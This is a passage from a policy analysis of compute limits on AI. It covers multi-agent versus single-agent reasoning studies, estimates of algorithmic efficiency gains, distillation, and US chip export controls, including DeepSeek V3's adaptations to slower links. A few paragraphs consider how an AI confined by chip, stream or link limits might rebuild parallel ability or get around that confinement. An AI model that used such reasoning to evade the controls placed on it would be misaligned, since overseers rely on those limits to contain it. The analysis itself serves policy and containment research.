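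Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more tightly. They capped thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and made each team share a single allowance. They tested four models, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The questions required a model to combine several facts, such as a person's birthplace and the history of that town. The table gives average accuracy for a single agent and three of the five kinds of team.

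| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Independent agents and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. The single agent led from 1,000 tokens upwards, but the independent agents had almost caught up by 10,000. This fits the idea of a minimum length, since by then each agent's share of the tokens was long enough for these questions. The agents in sequence never caught up. They split one line of reasoning into stages, which was slow because each stage had to wait for the one before, and they risked losing information in every message between stages.

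Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason to expect this. A message can't contain more information about the right answer than the text its writer worked from. An agent that has all that text and uses it perfectly will therefore do at least as well as one that has only the message. Real models don't use long or confusing text perfectly, so the researchers also tested Qwen3-30B on corrupted input. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones or blanked them out, the agents in sequence did better than the single agent. With 30% corrupted, the single agent was still ahead.

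Models often used far fewer thinking tokens than the cap allowed. On one set of questions with a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged under 300 when it worked alone and around 500 when it worked as several agents in sequence. The single agent usually did at least as well with fewer tokens, which strengthens the result, though Tran and Kiela warn that the counts for Gemini are approximate.

These results give no reason to think that limiting chips would be a good way to stop small teams of agents. The H100 in the example can run roughly 150 streams at once, so it could run a team of four agents. With longer contexts, it might have to run the agents in turn, which would slow the team down without making its work worse. The studies provide much less evidence about teams of thousands, which a limit on the number of chips might affect.

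### Several voices in one chain

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) argues that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B learn to imitate a conversation between people with different points of view within a single chain of thought. In its experiments, models' reasoning became more conversational when training rewarded only correct answers. Models first trained on dialogues also improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

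One model writes all the parts, one token after another, so an imitated conversation needs no more hardware than any other text of the same length. It gives the model some of a team's variety but none of its speed. The parts also aren't independent, because the model can see everything already written when it writes each one. In the experiments by Rance and colleagues, runs that got stuck escaped more often when a different model took over, which suggests that this lack of independence could be a serious weakness.

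A developer can also convert a team into a single agent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns each team member's role into a skill, a set of instructions that one agent can call on as needed. The single agent came close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. This worked only up to a certain number of skills, mainly because similar skills were easy to confuse. Grouping the skills into a hierarchy helped.

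In that study, people did the converting, and in the work on imitated conversations, training produced it. None of the studies here tests an AI that is deliberately trying to rebuild a parallel ability it has been denied. They make it plausible that an AI restricted to one stream could recover much of what a small team does, given enough time. But an AI working around a restriction might do better than these systems, because it could look for methods that suit its own situation, or worse, because it would have to find them without help.

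### Several branches in one internal state

Latent reasoning might let a single stream do parallel work without taking longer. A written token commits the model to one next step, such as one point on a route. If the model instead passes on a list of internal numbers, that list can blend several possible steps. Suppose every point in a network leads to three others. After four steps there are 81 possible routes, and a written search has to follow them one by one. A model that could keep the ends of all 81 routes in one blend, known as a superposition, would extend them all at once in its next forward pass.

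*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) constructs a transformer of this kind mathematically. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) examines whether training would produce one, by analysing a simplified two-layer transformer that learns to decide whether a series of one-way links connects two points. During training, the model increasingly favours links that lead onwards from where it is, but under mild assumptions this preference eventually stops growing. The model therefore keeps several branches open instead of committing to one. Measurements during training agreed with the analysis.

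A two-layer model searching a small network is very different from a language model planning something in the real world. A blend of possibilities is also not necessarily a set of separate lines of reasoning. For example, Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's blends were mostly guesses about wording. A model's width presumably also limits how many branches it can keep separate.

If large models did learn to search this way, a limit on the number of chips would do little to prevent it, because all the branches share the same forward pass. A limit on opaque serial depth would be more relevant, because it would restrict how far the model could follow the branches before it had to write something down, though not how many it could consider at once.

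## How fast the same ability comes to need less computation

Developers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computation, and the speed of this algorithmic progress determines how long a fixed cap on training would stay effective. Estimates of how fast the required computation falls range from a factor of about 1.6 a year to a factor of 60. At the lowest rate, it would be nearly 14 years before 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model as able as one that now takes 500 times as much computation. At the highest, it would be 18 months.

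### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure this progress by choosing a test score and finding the least training compute that reached it in each year. If the minimum was 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10²³ the next, progress was 4× a year. This means one operation with the new methods achieves as much as four with the old ones.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, describes two ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. One is to plot the model that reached a given score with the least compute at each date and draw a line through the points. There are often only a few points, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. The other way is to fit a formula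 that relates compute, date and ability across many models at once. This makes better use of the data but gives wrong results if the formula is wrong. Both methods are also less reliable because companies often keep their training compute secret and because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used a formula to study 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. People usually round this to 3× a year. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64×. Ho now concedes that the formula wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given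 time. The critic Parker Whitfill argued that this could have distorted the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

### Why newer estimates are higher

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the main training run. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, for example by teaching models to reason at length, and newer estimates include some of these gains.

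Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They attributed whatever k couldn't explain to better methods. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models:

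e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6× a year

Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, had enough data to estimate k. The first two gave rates of 5× and 4×, but the third gave 20×. Its k was lower, so extra compute helped less and better methods had to account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and put the plausible range at 1× to 50×.

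MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses the simpler method of fitting lines to the data. It measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after somebody first reaches it. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests and found a separate rate for each level of ability. The median rate was 16× a year. An average of the rates, weighted by his own judgement, was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

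The individual rates ranged from 2× to nearly 30,000×. The highest came from an ability level that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for its ability, not because of a major discovery that week. Excluding Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×.

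Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run.

A commenter objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, and that test questions leak into training data, so newer models look more efficient than they are. But the commenter agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. The commenter forecast that the training compute needed for one level of ability would fall 13-fold over a year, while Scher forecast 20-fold. Overall, Scher estimates 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

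Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study. Ho's own guess, in the Epoch AI article, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says it might change from day to day.

Catch-up progress is the right measure for estimating how soon a capped developer could match an existing model. It is a poor guide to how soon any capped developer could surpass existing models, because there would be nothing to copy.

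### What each rate would do to a fixed cap

MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is one five-hundredth of 5 × 10²⁶. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the higher figure roughly represents a leading model. The time before 10²⁴ FLOP could produce an equally able model is:

years = log 500 ÷ log (yearly rate)

A regulator could instead keep lowering the cap so that it never allowed more ability than 10²⁴ FLOP did at the start. The table shows how low the cap would have to be after three years, and how long a single H100 running at full speed would take to do that much computation.

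| Progress per year | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to match 5 × 10²⁶ | Cap needed after three years | Time for one H100 to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 14 months |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 54 days |
| 10× | 2.7 years | 10²¹ FLOP | 12 days |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 days |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77 minutes |

The cap would also weaken before it took effect. If governments took two years to agree on it and efficiency improved 3× a year, 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. At 16× a year, it would achieve what takes 2.6 × 10²⁶ today, more than half of the 5 × 10²⁶ in the example.

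*The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the faster estimates are right, a regulator who kept lowering the cap would be trying to police single chips within three years.

These figures are based on the assumptions that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a cap, and that an improvement that cuts a large developer's compute by 90% would cut a small developer's by the same share. Ho and colleagues also make the second assumption, and say they didn't have the data to test it.

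### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second assumption by retraining small models without various improvements to measure how much compute each had saved. The 2024 estimate implies a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, all the improvements they tested together gave a gain of less than 10×, and those they took from other research added less than another 10×. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a gain of 21.7×, but combining them gave only 7.9×.

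They attribute most of the missing gain to two changes that save more compute in larger models. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. In their experiments an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a correction in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text.

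Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the training runs of 2023, which they estimated used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The transformer accounted for an efficiency gain of 352×, the correction for 3.7× and everything else for 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve in 8.4 years what takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

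Even 2.1× could be too high for a developer under a fixed compute cap, because part of that gain came from growing compute rather than new ideas, and that part would stop. Suppose a company adopts a mixture of experts, a more efficient kind of transformer, and then changes nothing except its compute, which it increases every year. Its models would seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, even though they would always be twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

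The evidence for this dependence on scale is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results are extrapolated over a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute, which Ho calls heroic. He also points out that AI became more capable over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is nearly 80 times the 2023 level in the study, so a developer at the cap would already have the full benefit of both changes. Dependence on scale would be a bigger obstacle for someone training on a few chips, and it makes the bottom rows of the table less plausible.

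In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025 and found large savings in compute at levels well below the cap. Among major developers, the least compute that achieved a fixed, low score on a general test fell from about 10²³ FLOP to 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold drop in little more than two years, or about 6× a year. Improvements shared across the industry and methods private to particular companies contributed about equally to the drop.

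Compute mattered much more for the leading models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of these models' performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Shared improvements in methods had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A cap on compute would therefore hold back the most advanced models much more than it would slow the fall in the compute needed for existing abilities.

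The two studies partly measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes to a model's design, while the models that Mertens and colleagues compared also benefited from better data and post-training. Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of design and data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with published methods and public text collections from different years, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model. Between 2019 and 2025, better data alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better methods alone reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, which is the rate behind the 14 years at the start of this section.

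The experiment leaves out post-training, text written by AI, and new material from human experts, so the true rate is probably higher. Most of the gains from better data came from filtering the same web pages more carefully, which can't continue indefinitely.

Averages may also mislead if progress comes in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues found that one change, the transformer, accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Another change that cut the computation needed by a factor of 352 would use up most of a 500-fold margin by itself, so a cap could work for years and then fail soon after a single discovery.

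### Cheaper chips

Cheaper chips make it easier to exceed the cap in secret, though they don't change what 10²⁴ FLOP can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an increase of about 1.3× a year in computation per dollar, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 1.5× a year over six decades. At those rates, a training run at MIRI's cap that costs $1 million today would cost $130,000 to $270,000 in five years. Faster chips would also weaken a limit on the number of chips, unless the rules counted them by speed, as MIRI's do.

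Steven Byrnes, who estimated that an AGI could run on a gaming PC, tried to separate hardware from methods in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). His example is nanochat, a small open training project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

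- cheaper hardware, 6×
- better learning methods, 5×
- better use of the chips, 2.5×
- better data, 8×

He offers these numbers as one plausible split, not a measurement. Only the learning methods and the data would help a developer under a cap on FLOP. Together they give a 40× gain in seven years, or about 1.7× a year, close to the rate Patel and Han found.

### Larger models as teachers

A developer can also save compute by distilling a large model into a small one. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took about 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress. A cap that counted compute the same way would also miss the teacher's compute. Aguirre's rule, which adds in the compute for models that a new one draws on, would include it if inspectors could tell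 where the training data came from.

Companies rarely disclose distillation, so it is hard to say how much of the measured progress comes from it. Ho and colleagues left out the models they knew were distilled and still found progress of 6× a year. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will use existing models as teachers whenever they can.

### Longer thinking in place of training

Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, by thinking for longer before they answered, gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times as much pretraining compute. That equals about two years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. But Scher scored reasoning models at their highest setting, so his figures of 16× and 60× already include this effect. Longer reasoning also wouldn't narrow the gap between a capped model and a larger one that also reasoned at length.

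Longer thinking may not give another gain of this size. Scores tend to rise by a fixed amount each time the number of tokens is multiplied, so each further gain takes many more tokens than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* argues that developers could increase thinking time from nothing to about a minute, but that the world has too few chips to give models 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary requests.

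That is a weaker constraint on someone with one important task. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, far less than many criminals could spend. His critic replied that running costs matter for the hardest tasks models can now do. For those tasks, a limit on the chips that run models could still hold back an attacker who had got around the limit on training.

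### How soon the frontier reaches a gaming PC

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how fast abilities spread. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on questions about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't train for, as on public ones.

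The most direct evidence about limits on the hardware that runs a model is what a home computer can run. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a top gaming card costing under $2,500, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Even if the lag were twice as long, any limit that permitted a gaming PC would have allowed abilities that were the world's best one to two years earlier.

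These lags are weaker evidence about a cap on training. A gaming PC can run such models but would take far too long to train them from scratch. Developers also trained them when large models were available to learn from and rivals had shown what was possible.

### What would slow the erosion

Research on better methods also needs computation. A review of past advances, reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The 2022 correction is an example. According to Byrnes, the mistake it fixed made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it took many expensive runs. Some ideas also work in small models but fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute might slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

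Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would still permit very large experiments, so most of the slowdown would have to come from a shortage of chips or from restrictions on the research itself, such as those MIRI proposes. Finding better data may also take less compute, because researchers can test a filtered collection of text by training a small model on it and seeing whether the model improves. Patel and Han note that AI systems might eventually do much of this work. Ho expects a shortage of compute to restrain AI research even after AI systems take over the research. But he puts about a 15% chance on a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year, which would use up a 500-fold margin in a little over six months.

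The size of a model may also limit what better methods can achieve. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At the cap, a developer could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, or one with 7 billion on 24 trillion. The smaller model would take less computation to run but could hold less knowledge. Patel and Han say that developers must be careful about what they put into small models because their capacity is so limited, while large ones can absorb almost anything. They didn't measure this, and it is unclear how much the limited capacity would matter for a model that could look things up.

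A cap would also stop developers from training larger teacher models for distillation. Ho explains that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the computation that existing abilities need but can't produce greater ones. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling by about 3× a year. He thinks small models improve because the large models that teach them improve. If he is right, progress in small models would slow once the large ones stopped improving.

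This would take time, because MIRI's agreement would leave existing large models in use, and nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Developers could keep distilling these models into smaller ones until the smaller ones had learned what they could. The longer governments waited to impose a cap, the more capable the large models available to distill would be.

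## Limiting the links between chips: the record of US export controls

Fast links let thousands of chips train one model together. A limit on links would not slow individual chips but would make large groups of them less useful, so it would mainly restrict parallel computation. The United States came close to testing this between October 2022 and November 2023, when its rules on exports to China covered AI chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast links. NVIDIA responded by selling chips with slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train V3, a model it describes as state of the art.

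### What travels between chips

Developers have four main ways to divide training among chips, and they usually combine several.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the links carry |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, which it trains on its own share of the text | Adjustments to the parameters, after each batch |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few of the layers | Results for each token, as it moves from one chip's layers to the next chip's |
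| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture of experts | Each token's internal numbers, to its experts and back |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, because the chips can't finish a layer until they have exchanged results.

The effect of slower links depends heavily on how well a developer organises the training. Suppose a chip calculates for 10 milliseconds and then waits 2 milliseconds for results from other chips. Halving the speed of the links would lengthen each round from 12 milliseconds to 14, so training would take 17% longer. If the training method required 10 milliseconds of waiting instead of 2, the same cut would make training take 50% longer. Developers can also give the chip other work to do while the data travels, and then a slower link causes no delay unless the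 transfer takes longer than that work.

A limit on the number of connected chips is harder to get around. A group of 100 chips can do only 100 chips' worth of arithmetic at a time, however good the software is, unless it can exchange results with other groups by a slower route.

### Proposals for limits inside the chip

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 report that Belfield co-led, proposes limiting how many other chips each chip can connect with. Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human*, suggesting that two chips could communicate only with explicit permission from an outside "governor". Several governors could share control if the chips required signed messages from a minimum number of them.

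Chip makers have little commercial reason to add such controls, so some proposals offer them easier exports in return. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues on technical features that could exempt chips from US export rules. In December 2024, the think tank CNAS (2024) recommended that the Department of Commerce define security features and promise not to apply new restrictions to exported chips that had them. It also called for public funding for the research.

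These ideas are still far from use, and Barnett and colleagues found that they lacked even working prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that companies' willingness to install such mechanisms will depend partly on how much chip area and power they need and how much they add to manufacturing costs, but it doesn't estimate these amounts. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips, which might include regular location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A location check would show that a chip had gone missing, but it wouldn't restrict which other chips the missing chip worked with.

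### A threshold for links

The US export rules limited links without any new technology, by making fast ones a reason to refuse a sale. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from an agency of the US Department of Commerce, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met both of these tests:

- It could exchange at least 600 GB of data a second with other chips, not counting its main memory.
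- It had an arithmetic score of at least 4,800.

The score was:

bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800. The H100, at about 990 trillion, scores about 15,800. The Bureau would refuse most applications by default.

A chip was restricted only if it met both tests, so slowing its links was enough to exempt it. NVIDIA sold China the H800, a version of the H100, and the A800, a version of the older A100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the H800's links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. NVIDIA also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for language models.

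A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links. The Bureau had learned that some chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It didn't name these chips, but the H800 fits the description. From 17 November 2023, any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, regardless of its links. That included the H800, which scored more than three times the threshold.

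The Bureau also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, so it added a test of performance density, which is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scored at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Three chips that score 1,600 each have the same total as one that scores 4,800, and under this test each would need a licence if it was smaller than about 270 mm². A chip with the same score and an area between 270 and 500 mm² fell into a lighter category, in which the exporter could notify the government and wait 25 days for an objection.

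The 2023 thresholds count only arithmetic. A chip that scored just under 1,600, a tenth of the H100's score, would escape both tests even if its memory and links were as fast as the H100's. Such a chip could generate a single stream of text as quickly as an H100, as the earlier example showed. The thresholds were therefore much better suited to restricting training than to restricting how fast a trained model could generate text.

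The rules also restricted parts for supercomputers, which they defined by total computing speed within a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. In 2023 the Bureau said the definition was not meant to cover computers linked over long distances through the internet. A developer who spread training across distant sites would therefore not have been building a supercomputer under the rules, though the individual chips could still have needed licences.

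### How DeepSeek designed V3 around slower links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight chips each. The links between chips in the same server had a bandwidth of 200 GB/s in each direction, or about 160 in practice. Between servers, each chip had its own InfiniBand connection of 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice.

Zhao and colleagues describe these adaptations:

- They avoided tensor parallelism during training, because it was inefficient over the H800's links. They could still use it to speed up the finished model.
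- They scheduled the work so that one group of tokens was travelling while the chips calculated with another.
- They sent tokens to the experts in an 8-bit format instead of a 16-bit one, which halved that part of the traffic. The results came back at 16 bits to preserve accuracy.
- They restricted which experts a token could use.

The last of these changed the model itself. In each mixture-of-experts layer, V3 sends a token to one expert that handles every token and to eight others chosen from 256. If the 256 are spread over eight servers, a token could travel to all eight. The engineers therefore put the experts into eight groups of 32, one per server, and limited each token to experts from at most four groups. The sending chip transmits the token once to each server that holds a chosen expert, and the token then reaches the experts over the faster links inside that server. Limiting each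 token to four servers halves the maximum traffic between servers.

Much of this effort went into the links between servers, which were slower than the links inside each server even after NVIDIA reduced the speed of the latter. A developer with H100s and the same network connections would have had reason to take some of the same steps.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. This tenfold saving would have been just as valuable on chips with full-speed links. Another technique reduced V3's stored context to 70 kB per token, compared with 516 kB for the Llama model. So workarounds for slow links do not fully explain DeepSeek's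 low costs.

### What the constraint still cost

The engineers had to set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 cores during training to manage communication. If arithmetic was the only bottleneck, losing those cores made training about 18% longer:

132 ÷ (132 − 20) ≈ 1.18

This is an upper estimate of how many cores the slower links tied up, since an H100 would also have needed some for communication. The software also became more complicated, and the engineers asked chip makers for separate hardware to handle the traffic. But an 18% delay is small, and the developer still ends up with the same model.

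The shortage of chips was probably a bigger handicap. DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000.

Links also limit how fast a finished model can write, and here Zhao and colleagues give a calculation. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which travels to nine experts at one byte per number and returns at two:

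(1 + 2) × 7,000 × 9 × 32 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

The system alternates between two groups of tokens, so each layer takes twice as long. With 61 layers, a token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each stream to about 67 tokens a second. NVIDIA's later GB200 NVL72 system joins 72 chips with links of 900 GB/s, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second by the same calculation. Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure is theoretical and that real systems fall short of both limits.

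This gap is much larger than the 18% in training. It suggests that a limit on links could be quite effective at slowing a single AI, provided the AI is a mixture of experts spread over many chips. The 2022 rule didn't cause the lower limit, though, because NVIDIA had not slowed the 50 GB/s connections between servers. Developers can also recover some of the speed with speculative decoding. V3 guesses one extra token at a time, and 80% to 90% of the guesses are right, which makes it write 1.8 times as fast.

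### From slower links to remote access

After 2023, the US alternately tightened and relaxed its limits on chips' arithmetic performance. In December 2025, President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the H200, a newer relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau stopped refusing such sales by default and began reviewing each application separately. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to US customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and chips imported into the United States on the way to China faced a 25% tariff. The government also allowed sales of the less powerful H20 to vetted Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

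The H200 scores about the same as the H100, far above the 2023 threshold, so these sales reversed much of the earlier policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the Bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

By then China was also restricting the trade. It limited imports of the H200 to encourage its technology companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, roughly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explanation, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to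 China despite US approval* reports.

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how they rented time in data centres in South-East Asia, where imports of the best chips rose sharply after the controls began. The Bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited this, but it did not say so clearly at the time.

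A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with such rentals directly. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a total score of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. The total includes "linked data centers" that share work, so a company can't stay under the threshold by dividing one job among several buildings. Much as in MIRI's draft treaty, links help determine which chips are counted together, but the rule doesn't require anyone to make the links slower.

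The threshold would still allow a good deal of training. MIRI estimated that DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At full speed, 750 H100s could perform that much computation in about two months, though chips run well below full speed in real training.

### How far behind the controls left China

There is no clean measure of what the controls achieved. The closest is the four-month gap that Epoch AI found between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. This roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are mostly American. But the comparison groups models by how they were released rather than by country. It leaves out any better model that a Chinese company may have but hasn't released, and it counts American open-weight models on the Chinese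 side.

Even an exact figure for the gap would not isolate the effect of slower links, because Chinese developers could learn from published research and other companies' models, and could rent chips. Some also had restricted chips. CSIS reports that NVIDIA chips reached China through grey markets, and that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest they were trained on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, whose export to China is banned.

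The gap might also have been wider or narrower without the controls. Denying Chinese companies chips presumably slowed them down, but it also gave them a strong reason to use each chip efficiently and to support Chinese chip makers.

### A limit on companies, for national advantage

The Bureau's stated aim in 2022 was to restrict China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance, and it also wanted to preserve America's technological lead. The rules did not limit how many H100s American companies could buy. A rule that put China three years behind would have done much to achieve the Bureau's aims without slowing the world's most capable AI systems. A limit intended to reduce the risk from AI would have to apply to the leading developers as well.

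The experiment was also mild. NVIDIA cut the speed of the links by a little over half, and only inside the server. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggested limiting how many chips a buyer could connect, but the 2022 rule set no such limit. If each H800 had been able to work with only 63 others, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have formed 32 separate groups. The engineers would have needed a way to train one model across groups that could barely communicate, a much harder problem than the one they solved. V3 is good evidence that halving the speed of some links does little to stop a skilled developer, but it is much weaker evidence of what a strict limit on connections would do.

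The limit applied to a company, DeepSeek, whose engineers chose V3's design with the links in mind, tested their methods on smaller models and then trained V3 once. An AI confined to a machine with slow links, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy imagined, could not redesign itself this way unless it could train a successor. The record is therefore more useful for judging a treaty than for judging that kind of confinement, since companies and governments would be the ones looking for ways around a treaty.

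Anyone looking for gaps in the limits would look hardest near the thresholds. The Bureau set its limit on links between chips at 600 GB/s, NVIDIA sold a chip that ran at 400, and the gap stayed open for about thirteen months. The Bureau could close it by rewriting its own rule, but an international agency would normally have to persuade its member states first. That is a good reason to give the agency's head emergency powers to change thresholds, as the If Anyone Builds It draft does.

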